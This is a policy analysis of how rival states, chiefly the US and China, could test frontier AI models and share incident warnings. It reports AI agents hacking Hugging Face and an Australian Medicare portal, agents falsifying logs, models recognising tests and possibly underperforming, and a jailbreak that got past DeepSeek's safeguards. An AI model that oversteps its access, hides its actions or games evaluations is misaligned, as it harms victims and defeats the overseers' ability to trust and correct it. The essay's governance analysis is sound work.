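Compute is the simplest way to decide which models a treaty covers, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggested that states license any model whose training takes more than about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the figure in the EU's AI Act, and expected regulators to change the number as algorithms became more efficient. Since compute is only loosely related to danger, negotiators could use it only to decide which developers must notify their government, and use a short screening test to decide which models need the full set of tests. The testing duty should also cover altered versions, since further training in computer security may make a model much better at hacking than the version that passed.

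Before training, there is no model to test, but a developer can tell its regulator what data and hardware it plans to use, as Trager and colleagues proposed. Tests before internal use matter because developers use their best models in their own laboratories before releasing them. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they did so during a safety exercise.

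Tests before release matter most for open-weight models, because no one can recall a model once its developer has published the weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download and modify. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes tested it together and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If they had found something alarming, they would have had four days to persuade Moonshot to change its plans.

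CAISI mainly tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A treaty would have to be more exact, because "can help make a biological weapon" could mean helping a novice or helping a trained virologist. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers at SecureBio and other organisations published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44% of questions on laboratory problems correctly. Expert virologists scored 22% on questions in their own specialities. The result is worrying, but a government can't infer from it whether a novice using o3 could do the laboratory work.

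Developers know their own models best but have the most to lose from a bad result. Government testers are more independent of the company, though not always of politics. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost his post as head of CAISI after four days, and Tom's Hardware cited a Washington Post report that White House officials disliked his links with Anthropic. Testers also need the right version of the model. Developers often give CAISI models with weakened safeguards or none (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*), because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be capable of writing one.

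Publishing every result would be dangerous, because criminals could learn from a detailed report on models' biological skills which one to use. But the United States has moved a long way towards secrecy. Trump's executive order of June 2026 required three agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber skills of advanced models, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Washington and Beijing cannot promise to apply the same thresholds if one of them keeps its thresholds secret.

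### What a bad result obliges a developer to do

Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes had tested it carefully, but no commitment between Britain, the United States and China specified what should happen next, and Moonshot was free to ignore the test.

The worked example in the previous section put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if neither state tested and 2% if both did, assuming that developers acted on every bad result. Suppose instead that they act on a fraction *f* of the bad results. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10% − 8% × *f*. If testing lowers each state's payoff by 1, its payoff under the agreement is 5 − (10 − 8*f*) − 1, or 8*f* − 6, against −5 without an agreement. The two states gain only if *f* is above one eighth. If developers act on every bad result, each state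 gains 7. If they act on half, each gains 3, and if they act on one in ten, both are worse off than without an agreement.

A duty only to test still has some value because it gives each government information it can use under its own laws, but neither government can count on the other to act on it. If a model fails, a stricter treaty could require the developer to tell its regulator, add safeguards, repeat the test, and keep the model from the public until it passes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) went further and proposed letting a network of national safety institutes pause development when a risk is unacceptable.

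Heavier consequences for a bad result make honest testing harder. A company that faces a six-month delay after a bad result has a strong reason to choose easy questions, stop early or leave out the best tools. A government that wants its companies to win has a strong reason to allow this. A treaty with a strict duty to act therefore needs either testers who gain nothing from a pass or a test protocol detailed enough to leave testers few choices.

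### Each state tests its own models

The least demanding arrangement for rival states is for each to test the models on its own territory and report the results to the other. Foreigners get no access to the models, and each government keeps its own regulator. The obvious weakness is that each state is assessing itself.

States already review each other's reports on the safety of nuclear power plants, under the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994. Governments negotiated it after the Chernobyl disaster, when many worried about ageing Soviet-designed reactors. The United States, China and Russia are all parties. Each party regulates its own civilian plants and, normally every three years, sends the others a report on how it meets its duties under the Convention. The others send written questions about the report. The parties then meet in Vienna, where groups of countries discuss each report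 in confidence. The Convention has no inspectors and no penalties.

It does set out what should follow a bad finding. A party must review the safety of its existing plants and urgently make every reasonable improvement. If it cannot make a plant safe enough, it should shut the plant down as soon as possible, though it may take its energy needs and the social and economic effects into account. A testing treaty for AI could copy this structure, including the exception, which a government racing to develop AI would be tempted to interpret too broadly.

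The record suggests that peer review is better at informing governments than at making them act. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia closed their oldest Soviet-designed reactors, but they did so as a condition of joining the European Union. The Convention requires parties to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. Japan took part in the reviews from the start, yet its regulator remained inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Switzerland then proposed a binding amendment on the design of plants. The parties could not agree on it and adopted a non-binding declaration instead in 2015.

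Peer review would be harder for AI than for nuclear power. A reactor stays in one place for forty years, so a three-year review cycle leaves time for questions, but an AI model described in a three-year-old report would be obsolete. Nuclear operators also suffer when a competitor has an accident, because the public turns against the whole industry. AI companies may fear the same, but so far their governments have cared more about leading in AI.

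### Recognising another state's tests

Under mutual recognition, one state accepts another's test instead of repeating it. This spares developers duplicate work and gives each government a reason to keep its own testing good, since a partner can withdraw recognition if the testing becomes careless. Aviation has worked like this for decades, and Chinese regulators can trust a foreign government's flight examiners without sharing its politics. Trager and colleagues noted that Chinese law accepts a foreign pilot's licence if the issuing country's requirements meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency.

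Recognition requires that two laboratories running the same test get about the same answer. Ten members of a network of government testing institutes have been working on this since 2024. According to UK AISI (2026), they are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

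In the network's first joint exercise, a pilot in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers assessed Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its use of several languages. A larger group then studied how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, names Singapore, Japan and Britain as the leaders of this exercise. The testers put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. They found that safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. Both people and a language model graded the answers, and the testers found that the automated grader's reliability varied.

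The third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. Participants tested whether agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks (Australia's Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). The testers focused on methods and did not try to rank the models. UK AISI said the aim was to establish common best practices for testing agents. Even friendly institutes with the same goal had not yet agreed on a method. The United States belongs to the network but does not appear in the lists of participants for the language or agent exercises.

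Technical agreement is also not enough. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to models the companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. An American official told Politico that the government first wanted to make sure US systems were secure, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, although the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that Washington had earlier that year blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

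Britain is one of America's closest allies and has the best-funded government testing body in the world. If Washington hesitates to let British testers see a new model, it will not let Chinese testers see one. Recognition between the United States and China would have to rest on reports and shared methods, so it would be close to self-testing. Bessent's November offer to exchange testing practices would be a sensible first step.

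### Joint tests and the certification of states

A joint or international body could test every model in the same way and independently of developers. It would also expose each state's most valuable technology to citizens of its rivals. Trager and colleagues pointed out that some states are thought to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to learn technological secrets. They also argued that the IAEA was easier to run because the great powers agreed that other countries should not get nuclear weapons. The great powers have no comparable agreement about AI.

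Trump has ruled out such a body for now. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and he put the American lead at a year or more. CAISI estimated in May that DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, was about eight months behind. With a lead of either size, American officials would expect to give away more than they learned.

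Trager and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by proposing that an international organisation inspect regulators instead of models. Each state would license its large AI projects, the companies behind them and its big data centres, and would test models under its own law. An International AI Organization would certify the state after checking that its laws met agreed minimum standards and that its officials enforced them. Its inspectors would not need to see any models. Smaller countries without their own testers could ask the organisation to monitor their companies.

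States would enforce the scheme through trade. Certified countries would refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell advanced chips to those countries. Shipping has a similar system, in which the International Maritime Organization audits governments but cannot punish them, while other countries may detain or turn away ships from a state that ignores its standards. Trager and colleagues also suggested that countries should have to impose the trade bans to be certified themselves. Governments normally need the political will to punish a country that breaks the rules, and each hopes that another will do it. Under this rule the punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to act together to stop it. They acknowledged that if one large market left the scheme, others could follow in turn.

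This proposal suits middle-sized countries better than it suits the United States and China. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so threatening to cut off access has lost much of its force. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so a Chinese ban would do them little harm. Customs officers also cannot stop people from downloading open-weight models across borders. The scheme could work between the two countries only if certification gave each of them something new, and the United States has shown no wish to relax its chip controls. It also depends on states agreeing on minimum standards. For the United States and China, self-testing under a shared protocol is the most that looks possible soon.

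### Political content in the tests

A shared protocol needs a list of things to test for, and American and Chinese officials already include politics in theirs. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering their skill at mathematics and hacking, price, resistance to misuse and politics. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The political test contained 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, the security news site iHLS reported. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the misleading claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack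 Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

CAISI repeated the exercise two months later with Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, and reported a "CCP alignment score" of about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. These scores can't be compared with those in the DeepSeek report because CAISI had since expanded the set of questions. CAISI was carrying out Trump's AI Action Plan, which had called for an assessment of how closely Chinese models matched state narratives, as the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* noted.

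In February 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that tells companies how to check for the political content that the country's 2023 measures on generative AI forbid. It lists 31 risks, and the first group consists of violations of core socialist values. A company must build a set of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample. A second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. The model may refuse no more than 5% of those questions, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot silent about politics. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

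| | CAISI's narrative test | China's 2024 document |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 190 questions in the first version | At least 2,000 questions across 31 risks |
| What counts against a model | Agreeing with Party claims that CAISI considers false or misleading | Inciting subversion or separatism, for example, as well as discrimination and other harms |
| Pass mark | None | At least 90% acceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 or more |
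| Consequence | A published report | A public service may fail its government assessment |

CAISI can reasonably reply that it scored claims it judged to be false, and that a model that denies a well-documented massacre is inaccurate whatever the politics of the person asking. It also banned nothing, whereas a Chinese company that fails China's assessment may be unable to offer its chatbot to the public. But CAISI chose to look only for the Communist Party's claims. A neutral test of propaganda would also cover misleading claims that suit other governments, including the American one. The presentation was not neutral either, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek results as a comparison of American and "adversary AI" that proved American dominance.

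No model could do well on both the American and the Chinese tests. The US House Select Committee on the CCP complained in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) that DeepSeek's model censors information "pursuant to Chinese law". If DeepSeek made its Chinese service frank about the Tiananmen killings of 1989, its American score would improve, but it could lose its permission to operate in China. Negotiators who put political content into a common test would be asking either China to abandon its law or the United States to abandon its idea of free speech.

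### Hazards that both sides can measure alike

One way to find the line is to ask whether each government would call a result bad whichever country's model produced it. Both would clearly object to a model helping an amateur spread a deadly virus, because both countries have renounced biological weapons by treaty and an epidemic would not stop at a border. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which its standards committee first issued in 2024, warns of cyberattacks, AI that people can no longer control, and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

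Cyberattack is less simple. American and Chinese testers could agree on whether a model broke into a network, because the network records what happened, but they might not agree that this was bad. Both governments have intelligence services that attack foreign computers, so a model that alarms a safety official may please an intelligence officer in the same government. The two sides could still share a test designed to keep such a model away from criminals, but they would find it much harder to agree that neither government should have one.

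Neither government wants its models to escape its control, and both spoke of human control after the Shenzhen summit. Testers can check whether a model copies itself to another computer or hides its actions from its operator. They need to keep these checks separate from tests of general obedience. Otherwise, an official who thinks of control as loyalty to the state might count a chatbot's political frankness as a failure, and an American would then be right to reject the test.

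Tests of safeguards are the ones that most often contain a country's values. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The trick works the same way in any country, but countries would disagree about which requests are malicious. A Chinese official, for example, might add a request for a leaflet against the Party. Even the institutes' exercise on languages covered intellectual property and non-violent crime, which countries' laws define differently.

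Tests of what a model can do therefore depend less on values than tests of what it should refuse to say. Values still affect which hazards the capability tests cover and how much danger is too much, but two governments can negotiate those choices. Once they have agreed, the test result doesn't depend on either government's opinions.

The joint test of Kimi K3 examined only its cyber skills, so Chinese officials could dispute the method without defending the Party's version of history. Governments that want common tests would do better to put political scoring in a separate report, preferably from a separate office. A testing office that has called a country's models adversaries will struggle to persuade that country that its measurements are fair.

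### Models that recognise a test

Even a fair test can give the wrong result, because a model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. They scored how well each model told the two apart, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans.

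Anthropic found the effect in its own models. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it disclosed that the model had voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from one automated audit. Researchers then suppressed the model's internal signals for recognising tests, and in some cases it behaved worse. In early 2026 Anthropic gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, early access to Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. It had seen many signs that the model recognised the tests, and it thought the results would reveal little without much more work.

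This means a test can show that a model has crossed a treaty's threshold, but cannot by itself show that the model is below it. A model that breaks into a network is able to do so, even if it knew it was being tested, but one that fails may be unable to or may be holding back. A developer could also train it to fail. Negotiators should therefore treat a finding of dangerous capability as final and a finding of none as provisional, and give testers access to the model's written reasoning and internal signals. Loss of control is even harder to test for, because testers want to know how a model behaves when it believes nobody is watching.

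### Results that depend on how testers run the model

A score also depends on how long the model can work, which tools it has and how many attempts it gets. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually limit how many a model can use. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI researchers found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and anyone who can pay for the extra tokens could do the same.

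The Kimi K3 results show that whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how the threshold defines success. The simulated company network in that test has about twenty machines, and a full attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Within 100 million tokens, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. If a treaty told developers to hold back any model that "can complete" the attack, Kimi K3 would cross the threshold if one success were enough, but would fall far short if the model had to succeed more often than not.

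The number of attempts matters just as much. If a model's true success rate is 10%, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten attempts and 27% for three. A developer that stopped after three would report no successes about three times out of four, without breaking any rule. Even a long run of failures is limited evidence that a model lacks an ability. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. If the tasks were independent and equally hard, a model with a true success rate of 7% would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty.

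UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with their safeguards off but had to limit their tests of Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. They also warned that the simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. A treaty would need to fix all these conditions in an annex, along with the model version, the tools, the token limit and the number of attempts. This detail prevents quarrels, but it can also make the threshold misleading within a year, as computing gets cheaper and users give their models far more of it than the treaty's testers did.

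### Tests that wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and it stops being useful once most models do well on it. In its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI compared seven models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Their scores ranged from 85.5% to 90.2%, so the test barely distinguished them. On a set of hacking problems, their scores ranged from 16.7% to 73.5%.

Hacking tests are also becoming outdated. In the AISI researchers' experiments with models released up to February 2026, the best attempt at the 32-step attack completed 22 steps. By late July, four closed models had completed all 32, the strongest in six or seven attempts out of ten, and Kimi K3 had done so once. If a treaty signed in February had set completing this attack as its threshold, none of the models in those experiments would have reached it, but by summer several models would have, including Kimi K3, whose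 developer was about to publish its weights.

Secret tests stay useful for longer because developers cannot train their models on the questions. CAISI used two secret sets of questions when it tested DeepSeek V4. But rival states would each have to accept results from questions they could not see, and sharing the questions would let the other side prepare for them. The two governments could each write half the questions, keep them sealed until the test and publish them afterwards, but they would need new ones for every test.

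To keep technical rules current, ICAO's Council can adopt new standards by a two-thirds vote without a new treaty. A state that cannot comply must tell the others how its own rules differ. A treaty on AI could likewise describe the forbidden capability in words and leave the list of tests to a committee of experts. In a committee of two, however, each side has a veto, so the treaty must specify what happens when they cannot agree on a replacement test. If the old test stays in force, it will cover more and more models, and the side that wants to move faster will complain. If the old test lapses, that side can remove the threshold by refusing to agree on a new one.

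## What must be disclosed, to whom and how quickly?

A government that has tested a model, or learned that one has broken into someone else's computers, has to decide what to tell its rival. Saying too little may leave the other side exposed to a danger it could have prevented, or lead it to mistake an accident for an attack, but a government that says too much may give up its lead or reveal a weakness. The right balance differs between routine reports, incident warnings and shared safety research.

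### Three kinds of disclosure

Routine reports describe a country's models and safety practices on a fixed schedule. They might list the frontier models its developers have trained, the results of the agreed tests, and each company's plan for stopping a dangerous model. The state that receives them can base its plans on facts rather than fears, but it also learns how far ahead or behind it is and which laboratory to spy on. Reporting hardware would be particularly risky for a Chinese company, because an honest list might include chips that American rules forbid it to have. Negotiators could leave hardware out, but that would make any threshold based on compute harder to apply.

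A warning concerns a particular event, such as an agent that has escaped its operator's control. It gives the recipient time to protect its own computers and some assurance that it is not under deliberate attack. But the sender has to admit a failure, perhaps before its own public has heard of it, and may reveal a flaw that the recipient could exploit.

A country has a selfish reason to share methods from safety research, such as a way to detect an AI agent that hides its actions, because an accident in a rival's laboratory could hurt its own people. In the 1960s American officials let Moscow know about permissive action links, the coded locks that stop an officer from firing a nuclear weapon without authority. But safety methods can make a technology more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI on human judgments, partly to make AI safer. The method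 later helped turn language models into commercial products such as ChatGPT. Developers will therefore share tests more readily than training methods.

The American and Chinese texts of September 2026 promise a channel for warnings, but neither mentions routine reports. Bessent has offered to exchange testing practices.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which drew on emails and text messages that the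 government released in November. The break-in happened early on 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States.

OpenAI took nearly two months to notice that its agent had got into a Medicare portal in June. It found the incident while reviewing old training and evaluation runs because of the Hugging Face breach in July, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The company later said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

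The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day, so they read the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, but he wanted to know why the government's systems had not detected the break-in, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

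OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The case is still a good test of an incident channel, because the agent's behaviour was alarming even though it did little harm. If the portal had belonged to China's health ministry, Beijing might have wondered for months who had accessed it.

### Which events call for a warning

Specialists on the American–Chinese channel disagree about what should trigger its use. Triolo suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access in either country is a likely trigger, which would clearly cover a Chinese version of the Medicare incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the governments would probably focus on events that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Washington could have stayed silent under that standard.

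Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. After an accident, the developer has the logs and its government can explain what happened. A government may know very little about an attack by criminals, and it will say nothing or lie about an attack by its own intelligence service. A channel is therefore most useful for accidents, though the recipient still has to believe the explanation. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way.

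Officials have described the incidents to be reported only in loose terms. In September Bessent proposed notification of AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). In November he spoke of alerts about "serious incidents". The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had agreed on a channel for major AI emergencies. These phrases could easily cover different events. China's spy chief has warned that AI could threaten political and ideological stability, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. Beijing might therefore count a flood of AI-written political messages as a major emergency, while Washington might consider them free speech.

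The International Health Regulations of 2005, which bind nearly every country, set a more exact threshold for reporting outbreaks of disease. Governments must always report a few diseases to the World Health Organization (WHO). They must report any other outbreak if they judge that it meets at least two of four criteria: its effects are serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

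The criteria in an AI version could be whether an event caused serious harm or nearly did, whether the system did something its developer had not intended, whether it reached computers in another country, and whether other copies of the model could do the same. The Medicare incident would meet at least two of these criteria, because the agent entered a foreign government's server and OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". Such a rule would cover near misses, which are often more instructive than disasters because there is still time to act on them.

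Governments can interpret even a precise threshold in their own favour. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to warn others "forthwith" of an accident whose radioactive release could cross a border and affect their safety, but the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether it meets that threshold.

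In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists concluded that it had most probably come from the Mayak nuclear complex in the southern Urals, but Russia denied any accident there, and no government sent a warning. The levels over Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia might not have had to send one even if the release was its own. Neighbouring countries still knew from their monitoring that something had happened. Governments have few instruments that would detect a runaway AI agent as reliably, and Australia noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to it.

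### When the clock starts

Lawmakers usually give companies 24 or 72 hours to report a security breach. In the Medicare case, the choice between 24 and 72 hours would have mattered far less than when the count began. The table treats 12 August as the day of discovery, although OpenAI may have known slightly earlier.

| Rule | Latest date for the warning | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours from the break-in | 19 June | 1 |
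| 72 hours from the break-in | 21 June | 3 |
| 24 hours from discovery | 13 August | 56 |
| 72 hours from discovery | 15 August | 58 |
| What OpenAI did | 10 September | 84 |

A deadline that ran from the break-in would have required OpenAI to report something it did not yet know about. If the deadline had run from discovery instead, Australia would have received the warning about four weeks sooner, but it would still have waited about eight weeks because OpenAI took that long to notice anything.

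A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also gives a company a reason not to look for incidents. Suppose an incident has happened, reporting it would cost the company 10 in bad publicity and lost business, and searching its logs would cost 1. If the company searches, it finds the incident, reports it on time and loses 11. If it doesn't search, there might be a 20% chance that the victim finds out anyway, in which case the company would report within 72 hours of hearing about it and lose 10. Its expected loss without searching is therefore only 2, and it obeys the rule either way.

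A regulator could fine companies that failed to search, but the fine would have to be large. If the company pays a fine *F* whenever a victim finds an incident that a search would have found, its expected loss from not searching is 0.2 × (10 + *F*). That exceeds the 11 it would lose by searching only if *F* is above 45. Leniency would allow a much smaller fine. If a company that finds and reports its own incident loses 4 instead of 10, searching costs it 5 in total, and a fine above 15 is enough. If victims also noticed 60% of break-ins, the lenient rule would work without any fine.

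OpenAI searched its old runs and found an incident that nobody else had reported. A rule that punished it harshly for the result would discourage other companies from searching. But regulators should not have to rely on another scandal to prompt a search. They could require developers to check every run in which an agent could reach the open internet within seven days, and count the 72 hours from the date that check was due. Australia would then have heard by 28 June, 74 days earlier than it did. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, so checking would take considerable work, and software would have to do most of it.

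### What a warning should contain

OpenAI understandably wanted to finish its investigation first, but a recipient can act on a partial account. The European Union's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity allows for this by requiring operators of important services to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month.

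The first message between governments could be very short. It would give the time of the event, the systems affected, the developer, whether the agent was still running, what the sender had done to stop it, and whether the sender believed the event was an accident. The sender could answer "unknown" to any of these. The fuller notice would explain how the agent got in and which internet addresses it used, so that the recipient could search its own records. Neither message would need to include the model's weights or details of its training.

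OpenAI's email to Services Australia met this standard fairly well. It explained that the model had used the public reporting page to run instructions on the server without a password. It listed what the agent had read and created, named an affected page and file, and offered evidence and a briefing. There would have been much less to criticize if the same email had reached a duty officer in August.

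However, a reader can use a description of an unrepaired flaw to attack the system. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of software and network equipment to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Microsoft has suggested that the Chinese state uses such reports for hacking. American intelligence agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own operations. Both governments would therefore hesitate to send each other technical details.

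An agreement could let the recipient use the information only to protect its systems and investigate the incident, and forbid it to pass the details to its intelligence services or to competing companies. The nuclear convention lets recipients use the follow-up information freely unless the sender gives it in confidence. Limits on the recipient would be weak because nobody could check whether an intelligence service had read the message. Limiting what the sender has to reveal would be safer. The owner of a broken system needs to know exactly what is wrong with it, but everyone else can wait until the owner has repaired it.

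Secrecy also needs a time limit. The head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the Medicare breach without mutual agreement. There can be good reasons for this, such as a flaw that hasn't been fixed, but a government can use the same agreement to avoid embarrassment. If either side may publish after, say, 30 days, neither can use the agreement to hide a breach indefinitely.

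### Who reports, and who answers

Governments can pass on only what their companies tell them. Triolo told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them.

Both countries have parts of such a system. Under Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four. The rules mainly cover the victims of an incident, so an AI developer whose agent attacks somebody else may not have to report it. California gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition covers loss of control only if somebody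 is hurt or killed, so the Medicare break-in would probably not have counted on that ground. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. Both American laws require developers to report to state officials, who do not run the line to Beijing.

Australia had a similar gap. According to a briefing for the responsible minister, the Medicare breach had no regulatory implications. The government now plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

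The office that receives a report matters as much as the duty to report. Triolo expected the channel to need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. These staff would have to read a log, judge whether an attack was still going on and reach a minister at night. Sisson added that the leaders of both countries should hear quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The Medicare warning took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office, although no one thought it was an emergency.

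The hotline between Moscow and Washington shows the value of constant staffing. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between the two leaders took up to half a day to arrive. The hotline opened in August 1963 as a teleprinter link, and operators staffed it at all hours and sent regular test messages. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson and Premier Alexei Kosygin used it to exchange about twenty messages. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, Johnson told Moscow that the American planes heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. A future AI incident could need the same kind of message, in which one government explains an alarming movement before the other has to guess its purpose.

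American calls to China in a crisis have gone much worse. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on Hainan island. For hours American diplomats could not get senior Chinese officials to take their calls. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. Its defence ministry said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

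These failures had little to do with equipment, since the two countries already had a line between their presidents, set up in 1998, and one between their defence ministries, set up in 2008. Chinese officials are reluctant to speak before the leadership has settled its position, and Beijing sometimes withholds contact to show displeasure. The person who answers an AI channel should therefore have to do very little. A technical officer could have a standing order to acknowledge every warning within an hour, without commenting on it. The agreement could also state that the channel stays open during other disputes, so that Beijing could still close it, but only by a deliberate decision. Daily test messages would quickly show whether anyone was answering.

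### Incidents that cross companies and borders

In the Hugging Face breach, one company's agents attacked another company's systems, and for several days neither company knew the whole story. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, when it could see the damage but not the cause. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

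A reporting duty that applied only to developers would have started on 20 July at the earliest. If victims had to report too, a government office could have asked every frontier developer on 16 July to check its agents, and might have found the source days sooner. The office would have needed reports from both companies because neither's records were enough alone. The agents had falsified logs, so a warning based on those logs could have been wrong. Developers should keep a second record that their agents cannot access.

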